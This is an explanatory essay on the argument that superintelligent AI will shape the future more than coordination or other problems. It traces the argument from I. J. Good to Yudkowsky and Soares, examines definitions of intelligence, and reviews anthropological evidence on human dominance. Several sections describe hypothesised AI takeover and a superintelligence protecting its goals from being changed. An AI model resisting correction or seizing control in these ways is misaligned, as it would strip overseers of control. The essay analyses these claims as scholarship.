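# Whether intelligence will shape the long-term future more than coordination or other problems

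## The argument and where it came from

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that intelligence will shape the long-term future more than anything else. They conclude that how people build machines smarter than themselves matters more than war, poverty, bad government or failures to cooperate. They don't consider those problems small, but they think a far more intelligent machine could solve most of them, or make them irrelevant by wiping out humanity. The argument's best-known defenders today work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, though parts of the argument are older than the institute.

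A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. The difference matters because a machine that is better at science than any one scientist might still be worse than all of them working together. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or humanity intend.

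The argument has five premises:

1. Humans dominate other species because of their general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems across many different domains, including unfamiliar ones.
2. Much higher intelligence is possible, and people can build it.
3. Those who have it will control the future.
4. By default, they will not share human values.
5. Their control would last.

Premise 1 is evidence for premise 3. Nobody has watched a superintelligence compete with humans, so the argument relies on the one large gap in intelligence whose results everyone can see, the gap between humans and other animals. If premise 2 is false, there are no superintelligent machines to worry about. If premise 3 is false, the machines can give clever advice, but other powers can ignore it. If premise 4 is false, intelligence may still decide everything, but the outcome is good without anyone's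 help, so altruists have little reason to drop other work for it. If premise 5 is false, later events undo the effects of the machines' rule, as they might undo those of an empire.

### From Good to Yudkowsky and Soares

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, set out the core of the idea in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He reasoned that a capable enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that people would then hand all the problems of science and technology to machines. Whether this led to utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled it, so he thought it important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

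His better-known statement came six years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which began with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By this he meant a machine far better than even the cleverest person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

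Good therefore relied on premise 2 and treated premise 4 only as a proviso. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who quoted both passages in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, complained that Good had recognized the runaway process but not pursued its most disturbing consequence. Vinge wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

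Yudkowsky emphasised premise 1 in *The Power of Intelligence*, published by MIRI in 2007. He describes early humans as soft creatures without claws, armour or venom, and says nothing about their fingers suggested that their descendants would cut stone, let alone alter DNA. To people who say that intelligence is no match for a gun, or who ask where an AI would get money, he replies that humans invented both guns and money. This is a good reply to anyone who equates intelligence with book learning, but it is weaker as an account of who deserves the credit, since no single mind produced firearms or a currency.

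In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) used the comparison with animals as a warning. He observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and argued that the fate of humans would likewise come to depend on a machine superintelligence. His argument relies mostly on premises 1 and 3. He added that humans, unlike gorillas, get to act first, because they choose the machine's starting conditions.

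In 2015 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, set out the argument as a list of claims in MIRI's *Four Background Claims*. For each claim, it gives one or more opposing views, a short reply to each view, and a note on why the claim matters.

- Humans have a very general ability to solve problems. The opposing view, which Soares attributes in some versions to the economist Robin Hanson, is that people have only a collection of special-purpose mental modules. Soares replies that people readily master fields utterly foreign to their ancestors.
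- AI systems could become much more intelligent than humans. Soares answers three kinds of doubter here: those who think brains do something no computer can, those who think the algorithms too complex for anyone to program for centuries, and those who think humans already stand near the peak of possible intelligence.
- The decisions of highly intelligent AI systems will shape the future. Opponents say that no machine could outcompete humanity as a whole and that any machine would have to join the economy. Soares replies that a selfish actor trades only while trading pays better than taking. He adds that the technologically superior side has often won human conflicts, and that humans coordinate slowly and poorly compared with what software could manage.
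- Such systems will not be beneficial by default. Against the hope that AI will grow kinder as it grows smarter, as people arguably have, he answers that working out what humans want is a different thing from acting on it.

Soares calls the third claim the most uncertain of the four, but still thinks it is clearly true. His four claims roughly match premises 1 to 4, although he mentions human dominance over other species only in a comment on the first. He omits premise 5. He says that research should go to processes with high leverage over the future, but doesn't argue that the machines' control would last.

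Lukas Gloor gave one version of the argument in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which he revised in 2019. He first argues that human-level AI this century is plausible. He then argues that humans are not at peak intelligence, that the step from human to superhuman level could be rapid, that a superintelligence would by default be indifferent to human well-being, and that it would protect itself and its goals. He next considers the suffering that artificial minds might undergo on a vast scale, and finally asks where altruists should put their effort.

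Gloor makes the case for premise 5 in that last part. He looks for ways to influence the future that long outlast the people who use them, and finds modest examples in institutions. The US Constitution still matters after centuries, and the founders of the League of Nations failed to prevent the next war but influenced the charter of the United Nations. The goals of a superintelligence would plausibly be far more stable than either, because a system that judges plans by its present goal has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal. It might keep control for millions or billions of years. In a future without such a machine, whatever people achieve would "dilute" as societies change or collapse. All this assumes that the machine has a definite goal and protects it. Premise 3 also has less independent support than it seems to, because Gloor defines intelligence as the ability to achieve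 goals in a wide range of environments, and that definition already includes much of the control.

Yudkowsky and Soares took the argument to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, places it in a line of books that runs from Bostrom's through Max Tegmark's and Stuart Russell's. The opening chapter, *Humanity's Special Power*, covers premises 1 and 2, but the book argues hardest for premises 3 and 4. On premise 3, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. On premise 4, they stress that engineers produce a modern AI system by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, rather than by writing it line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers how the system will behave, so it may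 end up with strange goals that nobody chose. The book's online supplement, in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, adds that two minds very good at predicting will tend to agree, because there is only one reality to predict, but two minds very good at steering need not pursue the same outcome. Premise 5 needs little argument in their version, because extinction is permanent whatever the machines do afterwards.

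In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the reviewer accepts that a superintelligence with long-term goals and no particular wish to keep humans alive would defeat them. She says the book also relies on two premises it barely defends: that there is no near-term way to build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly but has no long-term goals of its own, and that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs. Both premises bear on what people should do now, the part of the argument that has changed most since Good. He wanted people to build the machine early because he thought human survival depended on it. Yudkowsky and Soares, who share his belief in a runaway process but reject his hope that the machine would be docile, want governments to stop anyone from building it, also for the sake of human survival.

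When Good wrote, machines could do very little. By late 2026, AI systems had proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. They had also proposed a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Other AI systems had translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and had found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted repairs. Genewein and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind and collected these examples, judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to match a typical person across most cognitive tasks. They estimate that effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency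 of the algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, though they do not rule out a plateau. Still, Gloor cited a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050, and few people now treat the question as one for later generations.

### Three meanings of "dominant factor"

Someone who calls intelligence the dominant factor in the future could mean that it limits what is possible, that it makes one future differ from another, or that work on it now changes the outcome more than the same amount of work on anything else. People easily mix up these meanings, and a factor can come first in one sense but not in another.

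Sunlight limits how much wheat a farmer can grow, since no crop grows in the dark. But the field gets about the same sunlight every year, so a difference in rain explains why this year's harvest was half of last year's. The farmer can't control sunlight or rain, and the most useful thing to do with a free afternoon may be to mend the irrigation pump.

The strongest case for the importance of intelligence is that it limits what people can build, since they can't build what nobody can think of. How well it explains differences in outcomes depends on what is being compared. *The Futility of Intelligence* points out that saying General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent does explain something, since he might instead have had more soldiers, better technology or good luck. A reader of The Argument observed that gaps in intelligence between humans are often small enough for such other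 factors to matter more, and that intelligence matters most only when the gap is large. Premise 3 concerns a very large gap, so the common experience of clever people losing to rich or well-connected ones is weaker evidence against it than it first seems.

Soares wrote in 2015 that, barring catastrophe, someone will almost surely build superintelligence within a century or two. If so, nearly every future in which civilization survives that long includes superintelligence, so its presence doesn't distinguish the good futures from the bad ones. By the argument's own logic, then, intelligence limits what is possible, but how good the future is depends on what the machines, or the people in charge of them, are trying to achieve.

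Even if intelligence shapes the future most, work on another problem may do more to improve it. Soares's 2015 list pointed towards technical research on alignment. Ten years later, MIRI's *The Problem* put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent without an aggressive response from governments, and suggested that alignment could take several generations of researchers. Although MIRI is convinced of the power of intelligence, its main demand is for an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, which would require coordination, the ability of separate agents to act together for a result each prefers to what they get by acting alone.

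### Rivals and critics

Coordination is the main alternative to intelligence, and Soares gave it priority before he turned to AI. The argument for coordination is that people often know what would help but fail to do it together.

Values are another candidate. In an online exchange, *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill says he expects people to spoil the future even if alignment goes well. Institutions are a third, because they determine who gets to use a powerful technology and who can restrain those users. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists two takeover dangers, one from the AI itself and one from the humans who control superintelligence. Other catastrophes, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, could end civilization before anyone builds a superintelligence.

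The critics attack at different points:

- Some deny that minds line up on one scale; a writer in The New Atlantis, drawing on the technology author Kevin Kelly, thinks it hardly meaningful to ask whether a dog, a crow or a chimpanzee is more intelligent.
- Others grant that intelligence is real and doubt that machines can go far beyond the human level.
- A third group replies that intelligence is not power, and Kraus names monitoring, tighter security at laboratories and billions of competing AI agents as obstacles to any takeover.
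- Optimists about alignment note that engineers, unlike evolution, can pause, test and correct what they are making, and can use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe.
- Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects to the method, which its reviewer regards as a chain of thought experiments and unexamined premises.
- Those who see AI as a "normal technology" expect effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone, arriving slowly enough for societies to adapt.

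## What "intelligence" means in the argument

People who make or attack this argument use "intelligence" to mean two things. One is cognitive ability, which is the ability to learn, reason, plan and predict. The other is goal-achieving ability, which is what an agent can bring about with everything it has, including tools, wealth, allies and institutions. A dim king with a loyal army has less cognitive ability than a brilliant prisoner in solitary confinement but can achieve far more.

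Premise 3 is that those with much higher intelligence will control the future. This is nearly true by definition if intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, but if it means cognitive ability, the premise is an empirical claim that could be false.

### IQ and the g factor

The intelligence quotient (IQ) measures a person's cognitive ability by comparing it with other people's. Psychologists first calculated it by dividing a child's mental age by their real age and multiplying by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. They now fit the scores to a bell curve with an average of 100. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that such a score is always relative to some group. That is a problem when measuring machines, because some might outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the group would change whenever somebody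 built a better machine.

People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as reasoning, tend to do well on others, such as language or spatial puzzles. This pattern is called the g factor, and the psychologist Charles Spearman took it as a sign of one general ability, g. Someone can have a high g and also a special talent, such as for music. But g describes how members of one species differ from each other. Researchers who look for a g factor in mice test whether mice that do well on one task also tend to do well on the rest. Finding one would not show how mice compare with humans.

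Comparing species is much harder. Rats learn some relationships far more easily by smell than through their other senses, so a test designed around human sight can underrate them. Legg and Hutter add that testers can't explain a task to an animal and have to reward it with food instead. When an animal fails, it's hard to tell whether it couldn't solve the problem or didn't understand what the problem was.

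Yudkowsky rejects IQ for similar reasons in the blog post *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). He imagines the Wright brothers designing their aeroplane to score well on a "Fly-Q" test standardised on the average pigeon. He also notes that figures on the market value of a high IQ compare only humans with one another, and asks how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund. So the modest link between IQ and worldly success, which critics of the argument often cite, is weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range.

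### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would work for a person, a dog or a computer program. They collected definitions from psychologists, looked for what these had in common, and concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." This is the definition Gloor uses. They then turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

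- π (pi) is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives a probability for what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will get. The reward defines the goal.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1.
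- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a very short program can print them.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so a 10-bit environment counts for 1/1,024 and an 11-bit one for 1/2,048.
- Σ (sigma) means adding up the weighted results for every environment a computer could simulate, and Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's "universal intelligence".

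One of their examples is a game in which someone keeps tossing two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, earning a dollar whenever it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

The weights are needed because infinitely many environments cannot all be given equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. They observe that IQ tests reward the same preference. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, a clever person answers 10, although a more complicated formula also fits all four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal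 to Occam's razor.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess better than any human, gets a very low score because it does superbly in one fairly complex environment, which has a small weight, and badly nearly everywhere else. It scores lower than a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, because the crude program can exploit simple patterns in a huge number of environments. Legg and Hutter don't know how humans would score, and suggest that we might not do much better than some learning algorithms, since so much of the brain is specialised for human senses. No one can calculate the exact score of anything, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that building a practical test from the definition isn't straightforward.

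The formula measures something much closer to cognitive ability than to the goal-achieving ability that the verbal definition seems to describe. Every agent faces the same environments with the same choice of actions, and none brings its own money or army. The real world is also only one of infinitely many environments. If its shortest description took 1,000 bits, it could add at most 2^(−1,000) to an agent's score. So a high Υ shows that an agent is good at learning and planning in general, but not how much it would achieve on Earth if it started with nothing and had to compete with people who already have resources.

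### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky's own measure, from the blog post *Optimization* (2008), depends on how small a target an agent hits. First rank all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences. Then count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one it got, and divide by the total number. Optimisation power in bits is the number of times one has to halve the full set of outcomes to reach a share that small:

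optimisation power = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

An agent that reaches an outcome in the best 1/1,024 of possible outcomes has exerted 10 bits of optimization, because halving 1,024 ten times gives 1. Reaching the best one-millionth takes about 20 bits. Building a working car takes far more, because almost every possible arrangement of a Toyota Corolla's atoms would be undrivable.

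When Yudkowsky developed the idea in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Hanson objected that wealth and power also help people reach unlikely goals. For example, a millionaire can get a yacht with one phone call. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't equate intelligence with the number of bits of optimization. He defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means hitting small targets in many fields without using many resources. Muehlhauser (2012) adopted this definition, reasoning that if two agents achieve the same thing, the one that needs much less computing power and time is more intelligent. If the definition ignored resources, natural selection would seem very intelligent, but Yudkowsky thinks human engineers would have produced far better designs with the same 3.85 billion years and the same number of experiments.

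The allowance for resources is hard to make precise. Hanson said that simply dividing by resources makes little sense, and recommended an economist's production function, which shows how output on a task changes with each input. Yudkowsky conceded in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that his division was "handwaving". He thought he might have to settle for ranking one mind above another when it does better with the same resources, without giving each a number.

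A commenter called Toby found a different problem. Suppose a program has to print 10 million binary digits so that no two neighbours differ. Only two sequences qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. Far more sequences would play as a pleasant song, so composing one scores fewer bits, although it takes much more intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that the first task seems easy only because a human sees the trick at once, and that someone guessing blindly would find it harder than the song. That is true, but it means bits measure how rare a result is, and a rare result may take little thought to produce.

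Another commenter pointed out that what a person can build depends on the society around them. He said that with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard he might be able to build some kind of motor vehicle, but on a desert island probably only a litter. Yudkowsky agreed that a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as its builders. So when people count the bits in what someone has actually achieved, they are measuring goal-achieving ability, which owes much to other people, including earlier generations.

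### Predicting and steering

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the work of predicting and steering the world. They call a mind more general if it can do both in a wider range of environments. In the online supplement's section *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, they admit that there is no mature formal theory of generality, and that they can't quantify environments and challenges well enough to turn their description into a formal definition.

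Yudkowsky and Soares's rule of thumb is to ask how much a system learns, rather than how much it knows. They compare two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to her office and a few shops, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way to a new address, avoid traffic, or even design the streets of another town. They think human learning is often more like Beth's, which would explain how people came to build moon rockets although their ancestors never had to.

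Reason's reviewer objects that including "steering" in the definition of intelligence assumes the conclusion. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a commute without driving the car. Steering also requires persistent goals, feedback and some means of acting. Including it in the definition makes it true by definition that every sufficiently intelligent system shapes the world, without showing that any real system would.

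The reviewer is right that a definition can't settle this. "Steering" is also ambiguous, because it can mean choosing actions well, which is a cognitive ability, or carrying them out, which takes more than that ability. A chess program that prints its moves on a screen steers in the first sense, but nothing changes on the board until somebody moves the pieces.

He also argued that language models only predict, and that the parts of an AI agent that set goals and make plans are ordinary hand-written software. This is now out of date, because developers train the models themselves to carry out long tasks. A system that translates a 500,000-line program into another language has to plan, notice its mistakes and keep going until it finishes. It therefore steers, though only within the limits of its tools and towards a goal that someone else gave it.

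### Vinding's objection

The philosopher Magnus Vinding, who wrote a point-by-point reply to Gloor, objects that writers on AI keep switching between the two meanings of intelligence. Gloor says that the agents best at achieving goals, "all things considered", are the most likely to shape the future, which hardly anyone could dispute. But AI researchers are working on something narrower, the cognitive abilities of machines. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Vinding calls this switching a kind of motte and bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a safe one under attack, and later returns to the bold one.

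Vinding's test case is a world in which everyone wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. (Since IQ is relative, he must mean that everyone thinks as well as a person who would score 200 today.) At first, cars would go no faster, engines and power plants would be no more efficient, and people would have no more energy to use. He grants that smarter people might improve these things more quickly, but he sees tight limits. Most engines and power plants already run at 15 to 40 percent of the physical maximum, so their efficiency can't double more than a couple of times. He adds that computing power has grown exponentially for decades while economic growth has stayed fairly stable, or even slowed a little.

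The test case shows that the two abilities can diverge, at least for a day. It shows less about the next ten years, when people with an IQ of 200 might change which machines they use, how they organise work and what they make. Someone who invents the solar panel is not limited by the efficiency of a steam engine. The economic comparison is a bigger problem for Gloor, though for most of those decades computers were fast only at a few narrow tasks, such as arithmetic, and people still did the rest of the thinking.

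Defenders of the argument can accept Vinding's distinction by using "intelligence" only for cognitive ability and treating the link from cognitive ability to achievement as a separate empirical premise. This is the best reply available, because it removes the ambiguity without giving up any of the conclusion. Soares came close to it in 2015, when he listed the human ability to solve problems and the power of intelligent machines over the future as two claims and gave separate reasons for each.

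But it also leaves them with more to prove. They have to show that a machine with far greater cognitive ability, which at first owns nothing, could get money, equipment and human help by thinking, even while people and other machines tried to stop it. They also have to show that achievement is limited mostly by thinking, rather than by energy, materials or the time experiments take. And they should compare the machine with humanity and all its technology, not with one unaided person. Vinding stresses that humans' ability to achieve goals already includes what our machines can do, so a better machine that stays under human control makes humans more capable too.

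Human dominance over other animals reflects a greater ability to achieve goals, but it doesn't by itself show how much of that ability came from individual brainpower.

### Whether general intelligence exists

Some people deny that there is any general ability to measure. According to Soares, Hanson holds that humans have a collection of special-purpose mental modules. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, went further on a podcast in December 2025, saying that humans only seem general to themselves (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). He argued that humans are terrible at chess because they don't have the memory to search through enough possible moves. Fast Company (2025) quotes him as saying that humans seem general because "we're general in all of the problems that we can imagine", and there are many that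 we can't.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but argued that the brain is roughly a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and so could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He found it more remarkable that humans invented chess and the Boeing 747 than that they play chess imperfectly.

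Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues answered him in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They write that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. They also reject the appeal to what humans can do "in principle", because with limited memory, time and attention, humans can handle only a minute fraction of all possible problems. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which says that no single learning method is best for every problem. Still, they credit humans with an incredible ability to adapt within the range of tasks they evolved for.

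Counting all possible problems proves little, because most of them have no pattern that anyone could learn, and a machine would do as badly on those as a human. Legg and Hutter similarly reply that, unlike their measure, the theorem assumes all problems are equally likely. The 747, one of Hassabis's examples, was as much a joint achievement as firearms or money, so it is better evidence for what humans achieve together than for the generality of one mind.

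Yudkowsky and Soares agree with LeCun that humans aren't universal, and they mention chess themselves. Their argument requires only that humans are much more general than other animals and that machines could be more general still. Chess supports their argument because it shows that performance above the human level is possible. Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to build a different system instead of general intelligence, one that can learn to beat humans at anything important humans do and can also do useful things humans can't. If someone built that system, it would hardly matter to the argument whether anyone called it general.

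A stronger version of the modular view would seriously weaken the argument. If skills don't carry over from one field to another, a machine could be superhuman at mathematics and still be hopeless at running a factory or winning an ally, until someone built or trained each ability separately. Vinding expects roughly this, with machines overtaking humans one task at a time, which would give people more warning and more chances to respond.

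Today's models are evidence against the strongest form of that view. One broad kind of training has produced systems that write essays, prove theorems, translate programs and find security flaws, with no separate machinery for each. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares guessed that the chatbots of mid-2025 were still less general than a human child and might be making up for it with huge amounts of memorised material. AI systems have since produced proofs that no one had found before, which memorisation can't explain. But in mathematics a computer can check answers quickly and a system can practise endlessly, so success there is weaker evidence of ability in fields where feedback is slow or rare.

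Leading developers disagree about how much current AI still lacks. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Hassabis gave even odds of artificial general intelligence within the decade, though not from models built exactly like the current ones. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that AI is already starting to pass the human level. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, falls in between. According to The Decoder, he would probably have called today's models generally intelligent if he had seen them seven years earlier, but he thinks they still can't learn from experience, which is the ability that counts by Yudkowsky and Soares's rule of thumb.

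Yudkowsky and Soares say their case doesn't depend on the word "intelligence". They expect AI to eventually acquire whatever ability lets humans, but not chimpanzees, build rockets and cities. But because they can't say what that ability consists of, they also can't say how close any particular system is to having it.

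## Whether intelligence put humans in charge

Premise 1 is that humans dominate other species because of their general intelligence. Almost everyone accepts that intelligence played some part, but people disagree about whether humans dominate because each of them has a better brain or because they learn from one another and work together in ways no other animal can. The answer affects what to expect from AI, since a machine could be highly intelligent and still lack everything that humans get from each other.

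### The case for brains

In *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky presents human dominance as the unexpected result of an evolutionary arms race. Five million years ago, predators had claws and teeth, and their prey had shells, horns, venom and camouflage. When one species grew a shell, another evolved to crack it, so no species stayed ahead for long. The ancestors of humans were soft and unarmed, yet their descendants walked on the Moon. Yudkowsky believes that intelligence, the "one trick" of a three-pound brain, made possible wheat farming, aeroplanes and the end of smallpox, as well as guns and money.

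He also stresses how quickly humans gained new abilities. They managed to fly across continents without evolving wings, whereas someone who had watched evolution from the start would have expected this ape to need at least ten million years, because bodies change slowly. The LessWrong page *General intelligence* illustrates the same versatility by comparing humans with bees, which build hives by instinct, and beavers, which build dams. A human can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside.

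In his 2015 list of claims for MIRI, Soares uses the speed of human evolution to predict how hard AI will be to build. The genus Homo split from its relatives only 2.8 million years ago, which is very little time for natural selection to produce anything complicated. He infers that chimpanzees must already have had the building blocks of general intelligence, and that engineers may need only a short list of key insights to build it. Because dolphins are also fairly clever, he suspects the building blocks go back to the mouse-sized ancestor they share with humans.

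This inference depends on what natural selection favoured before the sudden gap between humans and chimpanzees appeared. If apes gained little from extra cleverness until their way of life changed, the gap reflects a change in which traits helped them survive. AI developers try to make their systems more useful at every stage, so they may see no such jump.

Humans are also the only case to learn from. A forum writer, in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, knows of no pattern elsewhere in nature of smarter animals taking over. Lions and leopards still kill chimpanzees fairly often. The writer, who disclaims any expertise, suspects that humans differ from other animals in kind rather than in degree. Yudkowsky could agree, since in his story no animal takes over until humans arrive. But if humans gained their power by crossing a threshold, a machine that goes further past it might not gain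 a similar amount of power.

### Explorers who starved where others ate well

Many anthropologists credit culture instead. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, but argue that nobody is smart enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. In their view, humans succeeded because they learn from others, so knowledge builds up over generations beyond what any one person could invent.

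One of their examples is Sir John Franklin, who set out in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage with two ships, a select crew, an extensive library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and when food ran short the men tried to walk out. They all died of starvation and scurvy. Yet the Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived there for almost a thousand years, and their name for the main harbour means "lots of fat". They knew that caribou skins taken in autumn make the best parkas, and how to sew waterproof boots. To hunt a seal, they laid a bit of down over its breathing hole and struck when the down moved. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903, learned these skills from the Netsilik, and then completed the passage.

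Franklin's men had the same kind of brain as the Netsilik, so a difference in brains can't explain why they starved. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the expedition had more than a hundred men, while the local Inuit lived in small groups. The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better test. In the 1820s an epidemic killed their older, more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The group lost its kayaks, bows and fishing spears, and could no longer hunt caribou. People remembered these tools and had good reason to want them, but for forty years nobody could work out how to make them. When migrants from Baffin Island brought them back in about 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their numbers grew.

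These cases compare humans with other humans. They don't explain why there are no chimpanzees hunting seals on King William Island.

### Toddlers against apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) compared young children with apes. They reasoned that if humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should beat the apes by about the same margin on every kind of task, but if humans have a special gift for learning from others, the children should do better on social tasks and not on physical ones.

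They gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees aged 3 to 21 from sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans aged 3 to 10 from a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but had not started school. Each animal or child spent three to five hours on the tests, spread over several days. In the physical tasks they had to keep track of a hidden reward, judge which of two amounts was larger, or use a stick to reach something. In the social tasks they had to copy a solution that someone showed them, follow a hint about where a reward was, or work out what a person was trying to do. These are the percentages of correct responses:

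| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Reading others' attention and intentions | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for absorbing culture, and that the other abilities of human adults largely result from using those skills. But they admit that children beat chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about causes, such as telling from a noise where a reward was hidden. The averages were level only because chimpanzees did much better on the fourth task, which involved using a stick, scoring 74 percent to the children's 23. So humans may have a broader talent for reasoning about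 hidden causes, including other people's thoughts, which would be much closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by general intelligence.

Age is a bigger problem. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains still had years of growth ahead. Adult humans understand the physical world far better than any ape, and the experiment can't show how much of that comes from teaching and how much from a mature brain. The tasks may also be too crude to rank species. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Either apes are no cleverer than monkeys and ravens, or these tasks don't detect the difference.

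The gap in learning from a demonstration (86 percent against 10) is too large to dismiss in this way. A human ran every test, which might have favoured the children, but Herrmann and colleagues found no sign in earlier studies that apes do better on these social tasks with a partner of their own species.

### The collective brain

When people copy each other well, a group can learn things that no single member worked out. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, compare the people in a society to the neurons in a brain. They trace inventions to luck, new combinations of old ideas, and small improvements. At least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan. Darwin and Wallace both read Thomas Malthus before separately arriving at natural selection. In Muthukrishna and Henrich's view, a genius is mostly someone who has encountered the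 right combination of ideas, and the rate of innovation depends on how many people are in contact, how accurately they copy, and how much they vary in what they try.

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, had already built a mathematical model of this. Each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. They typically fall short by an amount α (alpha), which is larger for skills that are harder to copy. Their results also vary, by an amount β (beta), so a few learners surpass their teacher through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. With the probability curve that Henrich uses, the average change per generation is:

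change in skill = β × (ln N + 0.577) − α

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The group's skill improves if the result is positive and declines if it is negative. About 83 learners are enough to maintain a skill when α is five times β, but about 4,550 are needed when α is nine times β. So a population that fell from 5,000 to 500 would keep improving at the easier skill while slowly losing the harder one.

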